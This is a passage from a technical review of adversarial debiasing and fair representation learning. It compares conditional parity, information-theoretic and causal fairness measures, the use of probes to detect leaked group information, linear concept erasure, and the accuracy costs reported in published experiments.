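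During training, the adversary minimises a squared error instead of maximising Q directly, because the gradients of Q tended to vanish. If L is empty, the weights depend only on the sizes of the two groups, and the method becomes the representation adversary of Madras and colleagues.

Xu and colleagues compared their method with an adaptation of Madras and colleagues' equalized-odds method on three datasets. On the COMPAS data, where the legitimate factor has only two values, both reached similar levels of conditional parity, but the new method was more accurate. On Dutch census data with seven levels of education and on the Adult data with 14 occupations, the two were about equally accurate at a given disparity, but the new method could reduce the disparity further. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the adapted method, because its adversary didn't receive the legitimate factor. In Ghassemi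 and colleagues' later tests, the new method was among the best on only one of four datasets, and only under one of two measures of disparity.

Ghassemi and colleagues also showed that a small penalty doesn't guarantee a small disparity. For a yes-or-no decision, the penalty equals

Σ P(L = l) × s_l(1 − s_l) × gap_l,

where the sum runs over the values of L, s_l is the share of group 1 among people with L = l, and gap_l is the difference between the two groups' positive rates there. The factor s_l(1 − s_l) is at most 0.25 and shrinks when one group is rare. A 50-point gap in a department where only 1% of the applicants are women therefore adds no more to the penalty than a 2-point gap in an equally large department with as many women as men. Ghassemi and colleagues add that the penalty depends on which group has the label 1, but this is mistaken, since swapping the labels leaves it unchanged.

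Data also become scarce when L has many values. Suppose a developer using the Adult data accepts 14 occupations, seven levels of education and ten age bands as legitimate, which makes 980 combinations. Xu and colleagues trained on 30,162 records, an average of 31 people per combination, about 10 of them women. Even if a predictor labelled a quarter of both men and women as high earners, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 13 percentage points between the sexes in a group of this size. A method that trained a separate model or adversary for each combination would mostly respond to these chance gaps.

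Ahuja, Sattigeri and colleagues, in *Conditionally Independent Data Generation* (2021), offer one way to avoid listing all the combinations. They train two classifiers to distinguish the model's predictions from random ones. One receives the prediction and L, while the other also receives the protected attribute. If conditional parity holds, the extra information doesn't help, so training penalises any advantage of the second classifier over the first. Like Xu and colleagues' regulariser, this method shares information between combinations by training one network on all of them. But the results for rare combinations then depend on extrapolation from more common ones, which can be wrong.

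No method can compare groups where one of them is absent. Almost everyone listed as "Husband" in the Adult data is a man, so a developer who accepted that category as a legitimate factor would learn nothing about how the predictor treats similar women. Conditional parity requires less as L comes closer to revealing the group.

### Conditioning on the recorded outcome

When L is the recorded outcome, it usually has few values, so developers can practically train a separate adversary for each. Han Zhao and colleagues, who proved the bound on errors for representations, train one adversary on people with Y = 0 and another on people with Y = 1. If both fail completely to predict group membership, any predictor built on the representation satisfies equalized odds. The shares of the two groups that it flags then differ by no more than their base rates do.

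The method also gives equal weight to errors on positive and negative cases, which can be a drawback when one outcome is rare. Only a quarter of the people in the Adult data are high earners, and Xu and colleagues found that the method performed too poorly on that data to fit on their graph. Training one adversary per value is also impractical for most other legitimate factors, since 14 occupations, for example, would require 14 adversaries.

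In *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2022) used a single adversary with one part shared by all classes and another specific to each class. They tested it on recognising the sentiment of tweets in African American English or Standard American English, and on identifying which of 28 professions a biography describes. The protected attributes in the biography task were sex and the wealth of the person's country. The gaps in the table combine differences in true positive rates, and each debiased model is the fairest that kept the loss of accuracy within a set limit.

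| | Accuracy on tweets | Gap on tweets | Accuracy on biographies | Gap on biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 72.3% | 38.8 | 81.5% | 44.5 |
| Ordinary adversary | 68.1% | 7.1 | 77.2% | 38.0 |
| Adversary that knows the class | 70.3% | 4.8 | 77.6% | 36.3 |

The adversary that was given the class did slightly better on all four figures, but for biographies the differences are smaller than the variation between training runs. Its clearest advantage was more stable accuracy on the tweets, where the standard deviation fell from 10.1 points to 0.5. For biographies, resampling the training data alone, without an adversary, reduced the gap to 38.2 and kept accuracy at 80.6%.

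Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional Adversarial Debiasing*, argue for conditioning on the outcome when the training data contain an accidental correlation. Suppose that in a set of photographs, most dogs have light fur and most cats have dark fur. A perfect predictor recognises every animal, but an unconditional adversary penalises it because its answers correlate with fur colour. Among the dogs, its answer is always "dog" whatever the fur colour, so a conditional criterion does not penalise it. Reimers and colleagues proved this for linear models.

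They replaced the usual adversary with several measures of dependence and tried each in an unconditional and a conditional form. In one experiment, every cross in the training images was green and every square violet, but shape and colour were unrelated in the test images. The table gives the accuracy for two of the measures.

| | Recognising the shape | Recognising the colour |
|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 81.9% | 79.1% |
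| Mutual information, unconditional | 58.3% | 83.3% |
| Mutual information, conditional | 84.0% | 87.1% |
| Kernel-based measure, unconditional | 74.4% | 59.0% |
| Kernel-based measure, conditional | 84.6% | 86.8% |

Conditioning helped in every comparison. Reimers and colleagues also report that their conditional methods beat four existing methods, all of which they count as unconditional. But one was a version of Zhang and colleagues' method in which the adversary received the true class, so it also aimed for conditional independence, yet it scored only 75% on both tasks. The comparisons in the table are more informative because they change only the conditioning.

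On real photographs of cats and dogs, the conditional method beat the unconditional version at every level of bias where the two could differ. Its advantage over ordinary training was at most 1.8 percentage points. When all the dogs in the training set were one colour and all the cats were the other, it didn't help, because colour didn't vary within either class. Reimers and colleagues also warn that conditional measures are less stable when data are limited.

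They exclude cases in which the group is really connected with the outcome, such as predictions of absence from work, where pregnancy makes sex relevant. The results therefore show that conditional removal suits accidental correlations, but they are weaker evidence about real differences between groups.

### Exempt features

Dutta and colleagues divide the inputs into critical features, which correspond to the legitimate factors L, and general features. For a programming job, a critical feature might be a coding test, and a general feature might be reference letters. A disparity that the critical features explain is exempt, and only the rest counts as unfair.

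Their starting point is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The information that a decision contains about the group is

I(A; Ŷ) = H(A) − H(A | Ŷ).

In the two-department example this is 0.693 − 0.663 = 0.030. The corresponding quantity for people with the same legitimate factors is

I(A; Ŷ | L) = H(A | L) − H(A | Ŷ, L),

which is the amount by which the decision lowers the loss of an optimal conditional adversary. It is zero for the two departments, so the choice of department explains the whole disparity.

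But conditional information can be positive even when a decision is fair. Suppose a biased coding test gives everyone in group 1 an extra point, while an aptitude test lets the employer identify the people with high ability. The employer hires exactly those people.

| Group | Ability | Coding score | Hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Low | 0 | No |
| 0 | High | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | Low | 1 | No |
| 1 | High | 2 | Yes |

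If the four types are equally common, the employer hires half of each group and ignores group membership. But among applicants with a score of 1, it hires everyone from group 0 and nobody from group 1, which violates conditional parity. A conditional adversary would push the predictor towards treating equal scores equally, even though they don't reflect equal ability. Conditioning on a biased factor can therefore penalise a predictor for correcting the bias, which is worse than letting existing bias through.

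To avoid this mistake, Dutta and colleagues split the conditional information into two parts:

I(A; Ŷ | L) = unique information + synergistic information.

Unique information is what the decision reveals about the group that L does not. Synergistic information is what the decision and L reveal about the group only when combined. In the hiring example, all the information is synergistic because the decision alone reveals nothing about the group. Unique information is therefore zero, which is the correct result because the decision is fair.

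However, unique information does not detect disparities that cancel out overall. Suppose an employer shows a job advertisement only to skilled men and unskilled women. Men and women are equally likely to see it, so the unique information is zero, even though the employer has excluded every skilled woman. Conditional parity detects this disparity if skill is the legitimate factor.

### Causal paths

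Researchers can also divide a disparity by drawing a diagram of causes and deciding which paths from the protected attribute to the decision are acceptable. In the admissions case, one path runs from sex to the choice of department to the decision, and another runs directly from sex to the decision. Path-specific fairness, which Silvia Chiappa and others developed, permits an effect along the first path but not the second. Applying it means estimating what would have happened to a woman if the university had treated her as a man but she had still applied to the same department.

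Applying the men's departmental admission rates to the women's pattern of applications in the Berkeley table gives 30%, the same as the women's actual rate. If nothing else affects both the choice of department and admission, the effect along the direct path is therefore zero on average for the women who applied, and the entire 14-point gap runs through the choice of department.

That assumption may well be false. If the women who applied to a department were better qualified than the men, equal admission rates would conceal discrimination against them. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) stresses the pitfalls of judging fairness from correlations and presents a statistical test for causal hypotheses about the case. Xu and colleagues prefer conditional parity partly because it doesn't require a causal diagram. But a university that uses it still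 has to decide whether to compare all applicants to the same department, or only those who also have the same qualifications.

The blog post *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem* (2023) describes a more basic objection from the philosopher Lily Hu. Hu argues that it is incoherent to imagine changing someone's race while everything else about them stays the same, because race affects so much of a person's life. The objection has less force against a well-known 2004 experiment in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers identical résumés with names that suggested different races, since they changed only the name and measured how employers responded. It is more serious for a diagram that treats race as separate from education, address and income, so that race can change while the others stay fixed.

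Path-specific fairness can give the wrong answer even when the diagram is correct. In the coding-test example, the score is the applicant's ability plus a point for group 1. An employer that subtracts ability from the score learns the applicant's group, and could hire everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 0. Path-specific fairness permits this because the only path from group to decision runs through the coding test, a legitimate factor. Dutta and colleagues object that the employer could extract the group only by combining the test with another input. The table compares the three measures on four of their examples.

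| Decision rule | Legitimate factor | Fair? | Conditional parity | Unique information | Causal paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hire people with high ability | Biased coding score | Yes | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Hire everyone in group 1 | Biased coding score | No | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Advertise to skilled men and unskilled women | Skill | No | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Advertise to skilled men and unskilled women | None | No | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

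Dutta and colleagues constructed a measure that gives the right answer in all these cases. Let U stand for the hidden causes that don't depend on the group, such as ability. Their measure is the smallest value of

Uni((A, U₁) : (Ŷ, U₂) | L)

over all ways of dividing U into two parts, U₁ and U₂. Here Uni is the unique information that the decision and U₂ contain about the group and U₁, and that L does not contain. The measure is zero if, for some division, the group and U₁ are connected with the decision and U₂ only through the legitimate factors. It also never increases when a developer adds a factor to L, unlike conditional information, which rises from zero in the hiring example when the coding score becomes a legitimate factor.

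Calculating the measure, however, requires the true causal model, including the hidden causes. Dutta and colleagues proved that no measure calculated from the observed data alone can have all the properties they consider desirable. For practical use, they suggest adding an approximation of unique or conditional information to the predictor's loss. A developer who chooses unique information will never penalise an exempt disparity but may miss a hidden one, as in the job advertisement. Conditional information detects the disparity in that example if skill is the legitimate factor, but using it risks penalising an employer who has corrected a biased test.

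## Whether the adversary really removes the information

Adversarial debiasing relies on the adversary to detect whichever dependence on the group the developer wants to remove. Zhang and colleagues' guarantee holds only if even the best possible adversary fails to detect it. The adversary in a training run is one particular network, which may fail because the information is gone or because the network can't detect it. To tell which, researchers freeze the trained predictor and train a new probe on its representation or output.

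### How an adversary can fail while the information remains

Suppose a representation contains a number that is +1 for everyone in group 1 and −1 for everyone in group 2. The adversary learns to guess group 1 when the number is positive. The predictor can raise the adversary's loss by reversing the sign, which makes every guess wrong. The adversary then learns the new rule, and the predictor reverses the sign again. Over many rounds the adversary may be right about half the time, as if by chance, but a probe trained on the frozen representation would be right every time.

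Gradient reversal rewards the predictor for raising the current adversary's loss, and a confidently wrong adversary has a higher loss than one with no information. Training can therefore favor a representation that misleads the adversary but still contains the information, though this rarely happens so cleanly in real networks. An adversary can also learn too slowly to track a changing representation, or be too simple to detect some kinds of dependence.

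### The 2018 experiments on tweets

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) tested how well adversarial training removes demographic information in practice. They trained networks to predict either a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. The protected attributes were the tweet author's race, gender and age. The race labels came from an earlier algorithm that used location and wording to distinguish African American English from Standard American English, so they partly measure dialect.

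In Elazar and Goldberg's data, every combination of outcome and group was equally common, so base rates were equal across groups and a perfect predictor's output would have carried no information about the group. They trained an adversary with one hidden layer to predict the group from the representation, which it received through a gradient reversal layer. They then froze the representation and trained a probe with the same architecture as the adversary on the same tweets.

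| Prediction and protected attribute | Accuracy of the prediction, without and with an adversary | Accuracy of the probe, without and with an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 67.4%, 64.7% | 64.5%, 56.0% |
| Mention, race | 81.2%, 81.5% | 71.5%, 63.1% |
| Mention, gender | 77.5%, 75.6% | 60.1%, 58.5% |
| Mention, age | 74.7%, 72.5% | 59.4%, 57.3% |

Training against the adversary eliminated only 16% to 59% of the probe's advantage over guessing, even though the adversary's own accuracy ended within four percentage points of 50% in all four cases, which would suggest complete removal. With two groups of equal size, a probe that is right 63.1% of the time assigns the same label to the two groups at rates 26 percentage points apart (2 × 0.631 − 1 = 0.262). Anyone who received that representation could therefore build a classifier that violates demographic parity by at least that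 much.

Adversarial training had not removed the information even from the tweets it used. When Elazar and Goldberg trained probes on 90% of those tweets and tested them on the other 10%, the probes were right 58.1% to 64.3% of the time. On 166,000 new tweets, the probe for race in the sentiment model was right 59.7% of the time. Rare words may be part of the cause, since a word that seldom occurs in training gets few corrections. The tweets that probes consistently classified correctly contained rarer words than the tweets on which probes disagreed.

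These results show that the adversary's score during training is not evidence that the information was removed. The predictor may still have treated the groups alike if its final layer didn't use the information that the probe found.

### Why the leak did not carry over to new data

A year later, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019) questioned what the probes had learned in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*. They repeated the experiments on mentions for gender and age, but not for race, and tested the probes on texts from other sources.

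| Accuracy of the probe on | Age, no adversary | Age, adversary | Gender, no adversary | Gender, adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset, other authors | 67.9% | 53.5% | 56.8% | 53.7% |
| New Twitter sample | – | – | 50.9% | 52.6% |
| Another Twitter dataset | – | – | 51.6% | 50.7% |
| Blogs | 50.6% | 55.1% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Hotel reviews | 51.0% | 50.3% | 50.4% | 49.3% |
| Other social media | 50.3% | 50.2% | 50.3% | 48.3% |

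Outside the original dataset, the probes' accuracy was mostly close to chance. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the probes had relied on patterns peculiar to one sample, which contained only 436 authors. The main exception is predicting age on blogs, where the probe for the debiased model was right 55.1% of the time, significantly more often than chance.

The probes for the model without an adversary did no better on new sources. There was therefore little lasting bias to remove in this experiment, so it can't show whether adversarial training would have removed it. Barrett and colleagues make the same point. They also tested the old probes on new data without training new ones there. A probe can fail on hotel reviews because the representation contains nothing about age, or because it encodes age differently in reviews than in tweets. Only a probe trained on reviews could distinguish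 these explanations.

The finding is more reassuring for some risks than for others. An employer who applies a predictor to new applicants needs to know whether the group information persists in those applicants' data. But someone who knows the race of some customers in a leaked database can use patterns that exist only in that database to infer the race of the others.

### Larger, more numerous and more varied adversaries

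Elazar and Goldberg tried to fix the method by enlarging the adversary, increasing its weight λ and using several adversaries at once. None of these changes worked best in every case. For race in the sentiment model, each of the five larger adversaries they tested left slightly more information than the original adversary. Using five adversaries at once lowered the probe's accuracy from 56.0% to 54.8%, but using ten made it impossible to train the predictor. With λ = 5, the sentiment predictor was no better than guessing.

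The repairs also worked poorly when race and sentiment were correlated in the training data. The probe's accuracy was 60.6% with the standard adversary, 63.8% to 69.4% with larger adversaries, and 58.6% with five adversaries used together.

Using several adversaries helps little if they all learn to detect the same thing. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, therefore added a penalty for overlap between the adversaries' internal representations. They used the same collection of tweets. In the training data, 80% of the happy tweets were in African American English and 80% of the sad ones were in Standard American English, while the test data were balanced. The gap in the table is the difference in true positive rates between the two dialects, and the probes are linear.

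| | Accuracy | Gap | Probe on the representation | Probe on the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 71.6% | 31.8 | 85.6% | 70.1% |
| One adversary | 74.3% | 13.0 | 84.3% | 61.5% |
| Three adversaries | 74.1% | 12.0 | 85.3% | 63.2% |
| Three diverse adversaries | 74.5% | 8.4 | 84.5% | 61.1% |
| Repeated linear projection | 68.5% | 25.1 | 66.6% | 66.2% |

The diverse adversaries reduced the gap by almost three quarters and made training more stable, but a linear probe could still recover the dialect from the representation nearly as well as before. The projection method removed much more of the dialect information but left a gap three times as large. A developer therefore can't assume that decisions are fair because some of the information has been removed, or that the information is gone because decisions have become fairer.

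The diverse version had one more setting to tune than the ordinary ensemble, which may explain part of its advantage. The adversaries also had a tenth of the main model's learning rate, so they may have lagged behind it. Han, Baldwin and Cohn attribute the leak partly to the pretrained language encoder, which they did not retrain. Using diverse adversaries does not guarantee that a new probe will fail to recover the information.

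### Linear erasure

Linear erasure offers a guarantee by replacing the adversary with a calculation. The projection method in the table trains a linear probe, removes the direction that the probe uses, and repeats the process. *LEACE* (2023) introduced a formula that does this in one step. For a representation x with average μ and covariance matrix Σ, the erased version is

x′ = x − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ).

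Multiplying by Σ^(−1/2) rescales the representation so that its components are uncorrelated and vary equally. With two groups, the group averages then differ along a single direction. The projection P isolates that direction, and Σ^(1/2) undoes the rescaling before the subtraction. If each person's group is known when the method is applied, *LEACE* gives a simpler edit. For two groups, this edit subtracts the average of the person's own group and adds the overall average.

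After either edit, both groups have the same average in every component. Equal averages are necessary and sufficient to ensure that no linear predictor of the group has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss such as cross-entropy. The formula also changes the representation as little as possible, measured by squared distance.

But linear erasure is guaranteed to work only against linear predictors. If groups have the same average but vary by different amounts, linear erasure leaves that difference in place, as a linear adversary would, and a nonlinear probe can still use it to tell the groups apart.

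*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the guarantee also covers only the data used to calculate the formula. A linear probe trained and tested on those data will score exactly at chance by construction, so its failure doesn't show whether the information is removed from new people's data.

Linear erasure also does not take the outcome into account. He and colleagues studied chest X-rays in which the outcome was a collapsed lung and the information to remove was the presence of a chest tube, a sign of earlier treatment. After erasure, a probe on the representation predicted the tube less well than the diagnosis alone did. But among patients with the same diagnosis, probes could still detect the tube. An auditor who saw only the first result might wrongly conclude that the representation contained no information about the tube beyond what the diagnosis provided.

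He and colleagues therefore developed a version that equalises the groups' averages separately for patients with and without a collapsed lung. It recovered most of the accuracy lost to ordinary erasure, with about as much leakage within each diagnosis. They also proved that if the outcome and the attribute are associated, no representation can block linear probes both overall and within each outcome class while keeping a linear signal about the outcome. This is the linear counterpart of Matsui Smola and Smola's theorem, so a developer has to choose whether to prevent leakage overall or within each outcome class.

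Researchers are now trying to extend erasure to nonlinear probes. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, remove the information gradually and measure how much useful information is lost as they do so. They report a better trade-off than earlier methods, especially on the representations of more capable models. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) derives a guarantee against nonlinear probes from two conditions. The erased representation must be independent of the attribute, and the erased representation and the attribute together must be enough to reconstruct the original. A developer still has to verify that training has achieved independence, which is the same difficulty as in adversarial training.

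### Large-scale tests of fair representations

Cerrato and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect that information about the protected attribute remains. If a network always maps different inputs to different representations, the representation keeps all the information in the input, including whatever reveals the protected attribute. They present this as an impossibility theorem for deterministic networks with activation functions such as tanh, which never map two different numbers to the same one.

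The theorem applies only to some networks, because its proof assumes that every complete layer maps different inputs to different outputs. A layer that gives one of its input values a weight of exactly zero can violate this assumption. The theorem also doesn't cover networks that add random noise or round their values. Even when information survives in principle, it may depend on differences too small for any realistic probe to use.

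The experiments by Cerrato and colleagues are therefore more informative than the theorem. They compared eight methods on six datasets and searched for leaks with software that tries many types of probe. As they increased the weight on fairness, the probes' success fell towards chance for the four methods that used random noise or coarse rounding. For the other four, including an adversarial method with gradient reversal, the probes' success stayed well above chance at many or all weights. On the COMPAS data, the adversarial model's decisions were mostly fair at high weights, but its representation still revealed race.

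Cerrato and colleagues suggest that a weak classifier can explain such cases. If the outcome correlates with the group, a model that predicts the outcome badly will also differentiate less between groups. But the tuning may have disadvantaged the adversary. With the fairness term switched off, they chose each method's settings from 100 random combinations to maximise the AUC for the outcome. They then changed only the fairness weight. Settings that suit ordinary training may not keep a predictor and an adversary in balance.

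A representation that passes a test for one prediction can also fail when used for another. In *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning*, Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark called TransFair to test this on census and health-insurance data. They trained representations to predict one outcome, such as high income, and then used them to train classifiers for four other outcomes. Results were reasonable for closely related outcomes and much worse for unrelated ones. On the health data, some classifiers for weakly related outcomes violated demographic parity more than classifiers trained on the original data.

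This could not happen if the representations were independent of the protected attribute. It is only indirect evidence about adversarial debiasing, because none of the five benchmarked methods was a standard adversarial one. Pouget and colleagues tried a wide range of settings for each method, so poor tuning is a less likely explanation here.

### Adversaries and direct penalties

A developer who needs only fair decisions can replace the adversary with a direct penalty on the dependence between the scores and group membership. This avoids training a second network, which could lag behind the predictor.

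Han, Chi and colleagues (2023), in *FFB*, compared the two approaches in a benchmark of 45,079 training runs on 14 datasets. For most methods, a larger fairness weight reliably increased fairness and reduced accuracy. This pattern did not hold for adversarial debiasing, even though they used gradient reversal to make it more stable. HSIC, a direct penalty that can detect nonlinear dependence between the predictions and the group, gave the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

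Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, report a starker difference on the Adult data, with sex as the protected attribute. One of their two penalties is simply the difference between men's and women's average scores. The other, which they propose themselves, compares the two groups' whole distributions of scores, p and q, through

D(p, q) = −log[(∫pq)² / (∫p² ∫q²)],

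which is zero only if the distributions are identical. The table gives averages and standard deviations in percentage points.

| | Accuracy | Gap in the share predicted to be high earners | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 85.6% | 16.52 ± 0.91 | 8.43 ± 3.20 |
| Adversary | 81.6% | 16.3 ± 7.5 | 14.2 ± 8.6 |
| Penalty on average scores | 82.4% | 1.29 ± 0.95 | 20.15 ± 1.13 |
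| Penalty on whole distributions | 83.0% | 2.13 ± 0.89 | 2.35 ± 1.15 |

On average, the adversary lowered accuracy by four points and did not change the parity gap. The standard deviation was large, with some runs much better than others and some worse than no debiasing.

The comparison probably understates what an adversary can do. Liu and colleagues list ten fairness weights for the adversary, from 0.5 to 3.5, and fifteen for their own penalty, from a millionth to 150. They used the same learning rate and schedule for every method on the tabular data. Zhang and colleagues increased the adversary's influence during training, as is also done in Fairlearn's guide, but Liu and colleagues don't report doing so.

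The result for their own penalty is also uncertain. It depends on a smoothing setting, the bandwidth. They report a bandwidth of 10 in the main experiments, but a separate test on the Adult data with that value shows a parity gap of 20.27 points. This problem doesn't affect the simpler penalty, and the earlier benchmark also favours direct penalties. The two studies are not entirely independent, because they use the same prepared version of the Adult data, but together they give a developer good reason to try a direct penalty first when only the decisions matter.

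A direct penalty can also miss differences between groups. The penalty on average scores nearly achieved parity, but it more than doubled the gap in true positive rates, which it doesn't measure. It also misses differences in how the groups' scores are distributed when the averages are equal. And a penalty on the scores doesn't guarantee anything about the representation.

### What to test before claiming removal

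Which test is needed depends on the claim. A developer who claims only that decisions satisfy demographic parity or equalized odds does not need a probe and can measure the relevant rates directly, at the threshold the organisation will use and on people whose data was not used in training. But the developer should train the model several times, because a method whose parity gap has a standard deviation of 7.5 points can look successful in a single run.

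A claim that the representation itself contains no group information must be tested with probes, which are models trained to predict group membership from the representation. The developer should freeze the representation, train several kinds of probe on it, including nonlinear ones, and test them on people whose data wasn't used to train them. Running the same probes on a model without debiasing shows whether they can find the information when it is present. If the representation will be used for a different population, the developer needs labelled examples from that population to train new probes, since the old ones may fail there even if the representation still contains group information.

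The developer should compare the probe's accuracy with the accuracy of always guessing the larger group. For conditional removal, the comparison should instead be with a model that receives only the legitimate factors or the outcome. Conditional removal also requires checking each class separately, because an average can hide a leak in one of them. Small samples can't establish whether there is a leak. With 2,500 test people in two equal groups, the probe's accuracy has a standard error of one percentage point, so a result of 50% is compatible with a small leak.

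Even a thorough search can only show that the probes tried failed to recover the information, because a better probe may exist. This evidence may be enough for an organisation that uses its own predictor. An organisation that publishes a representation cannot control which probes other people train, so it should claim complete removal only if it has a guarantee that covers nonlinear probes and people outside the training data.

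## What removal costs, and who bears the cost

A model that hides group membership usually predicts less well, but the measured losses range from almost nothing to about half of what the model had learned. Many methods remove only part of the group information, and the loss tends to be small when they remove little. The loss also depends on how much the groups' base rates differ, which dependence on group membership the developer removes, and how strongly training penalises that dependence.

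### Full and conditional removal on seven tasks

Parikh and colleagues compared full removal with removal within each outcome class on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. To increase the conflict between accuracy and parity, they deleted half of the positive cases from the group with the lower base rate. In the Dutch census, for example, 33% of women and 63% of men have a high-level occupation, and the deletion lowered the women's share to 20%.

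These experiments mainly use a normalizing flow rather than an adversary. The flow estimates how the data are distributed in each group and learns a transformation that makes the distributions match. Each cell in the table has three figures, for no removal, full removal and conditional removal. Gaps are in percentage points, and an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Task and protected attribute | Gap in base rates | AUC | Equalized-odds gap |
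|---|---|---|---|
| High income (Adult), sex | 25 | 0.89, 0.79, 0.86 | 28, 40, 8 |
| High-level occupation (Dutch census), sex | 42 | 0.90, 0.71, 0.89 | 5, 31, 3 |
| Violent crime in a community, racial composition | 54 | 0.85, 0.67, 0.85 | 20, 28, 28 |
| Credit default in Taiwan, sex | 13 | 0.75, 0.68, 0.75 | 8, 14, 1 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS), race | 30 | 0.71, 0.64, 0.69 | 15, 11, 4 |
| Fluid in the lungs (X-ray), sex | 10 | 0.84, 0.83, 0.83 | 10, 5, 2 |
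| Enlarged heart (X-ray), sex | 8 | 0.85, 0.84, 0.84 | 9, 5, 1 |

On the Dutch data, full removal cut the parity gap from 30 points to 1, but it raised the equalized-odds gap from 5 points to 31, and the model lost almost half of its advantage over guessing. The model's scores also overstated women's chances of a high-level occupation by 22 points on average and understated men's by the same amount. The deleted cases don't explain these results, because with the original base rates full removal gave the same AUC and an equalized-odds gap of 27 points. Conditional removal kept the AUC at 0.89 but left a parity gap of 27 points.

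The other tasks make a weaker case against full removal. Full removal narrowed the equalized-odds gap in three of the seven, including both X-ray tasks, where it lowered AUC by only 0.01. Conditional removal is meant to narrow that gap, but it widened it on the crime data. Parikh and colleagues attribute this to the small sample, which has fewer than 80 communities in one of the classes.

The gaps also depend on the threshold. The table uses the one that maximises the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. At a threshold of 0.5, full removal widened the equalized-odds gap only on the Dutch data. On the Adult data it narrowed the gap from 39 points to 6, but the model was right 78% of the time, about as often as a model that predicts a low income for everyone. A model that rarely predicts a positive outcome has small gaps because it gives nearly everyone the same prediction.

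The figures for conditional removal are less certain than those for full removal, because the paper's list of individual runs contradicts them. For the Adult data, the list gives equalized-odds gaps of 41 to 48 points, not 8, which would make conditional removal no better than full removal on that measure. Probes could still recover sex within each class quite well in those runs, so they may have used a different setting of the method. Conditional removal has the higher AUC in both sets of figures.

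### Where the losses came from

Some of the loss follows from demographic parity itself, which requires both groups to have the same distribution of scores. If their base rates differ, even a model that ranks everyone correctly within each group must score some positive cases from one group below negative cases from the other. The original Dutch data has about as many women as men, and with the altered base rates, no model that satisfies parity can have an AUC above 0.91. This limit depends on the gap in base rates, as does the minimum number of errors under parity. For the Taiwanese credit data the limit is about 0.99, so parity can explain little of the fall from 0.75 to 0.68.

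Much of the remaining loss comes from removing group information from the whole representation. When Parikh and colleagues equalised only the final scores on the Dutch data, the parity gap was again below one point, but the AUC was 0.81 instead of 0.71. An organisation that needed only equal decisions could therefore have avoided more than half of the original loss. However, the equalized-odds gap was still 26 points.

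The X-ray models probably lost so little because much of the information about sex in an X-ray is unrelated to the disease. Probes on the ordinary models recovered sex with an AUC of 0.98, far better than the diagnosis alone would allow. The flow lowered this to between 0.62 and 0.64, so even the strongest setting left some information about sex. The tabular models, by contrast, had only a few inputs, such as education and marital status, and most of those also helped predict the outcome.

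A moderate penalty worked better than the strongest one on the X-rays if the aim was equalized odds.

| Full removal on X-rays | AUC | Parity gap | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid in the lungs, medium strength | 0.835 | 7.0 | 1.9 |
| Fluid in the lungs, strongest | 0.830 | 0.9 | 4.8 |
| Enlarged heart, medium strength | 0.845 | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Enlarged heart, strongest | 0.840 | 0.5 | 5.1 |

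A likely reason is overcorrection. The ordinary models' parity gaps were larger than the gaps in base rates, which suggests that they flagged men too readily. A moderate penalty removes that excess. A stronger one equalizes the shares of men and women flagged, and because more men than women in these data have each condition, ill men are then less likely to be detected than ill women. At medium strength, full removal lowered the equalized-odds gap about as far as the strongest conditional removal.

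Parity achieved through full removal may also not last. Parikh and colleagues trained models on data with equal base rates and tested them on data with increasingly unequal base rates. The parity gap under full removal grew from 2 points to 19, while the equalized-odds gap under conditional removal stayed between 3 and 5. A group's overall score distribution combines the scores of its positive and negative cases, so it shifts when their proportions change, but the distribution within each class stays the same as long as the cases in that class look the same as before.

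### Screening for COVID-19

Yang, Soltan and colleagues (2023) report the best-known favourable result from a hospital setting in *An adversarial training framework for mitigating algorithmic biases in clinical machine learning*. They trained a neural network to detect COVID-19 from emergency patients' blood tests and vital signs, using an adversary to aim for equalized odds. The training data came from Oxford, where they matched 701 confirmed first-wave cases with pre-pandemic patients. The adversary was trained to identify a patient's ethnic group from the predicted probability and the true infection status. They also added the ratio L_P/L_A to the predictor's loss, which strengthens the push against the adversary early in training.

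They tested the model on 72,223 patients, from a later period at Oxford and from three other hospital trusts. The AUC rose slightly at Oxford, stayed at 0.894 in Bedfordshire and fell by at most 0.01 in Portsmouth and Birmingham. To compare more than two ethnic groups, they calculated the standard deviation of the groups' true positive rates and of their false positive rates. The table gives both standard deviations in percentage points, without and with the adversary.

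| | Infected patients | Spread of true positive rates | Spread of false positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 2,012 | 3.87, 2.24 | 5.74, 5.39 |
| Portsmouth | 2,005 | 4.90, 4.80 | 3.61, 3.61 |
| Birmingham | 439 | 9.85, 9.75 | 5.10, 3.87 |
| Bedfordshire | 144 | 9.64, 9.54 | 10.39, 9.70 |

The gap in detection rates between groups fell clearly at Oxford but by only a tenth of a point elsewhere. False positive rates became noticeably more equal in Birmingham. Differences of a tenth of a point are meaningless with samples this small. If a group contains ten infected patients and the model detects 85% of such patients on average, the group's measured detection rate has a standard deviation of 11 points from chance alone. Birmingham had 41 Chinese patients in total, infected or not, and Bedfordshire had ten or fewer.

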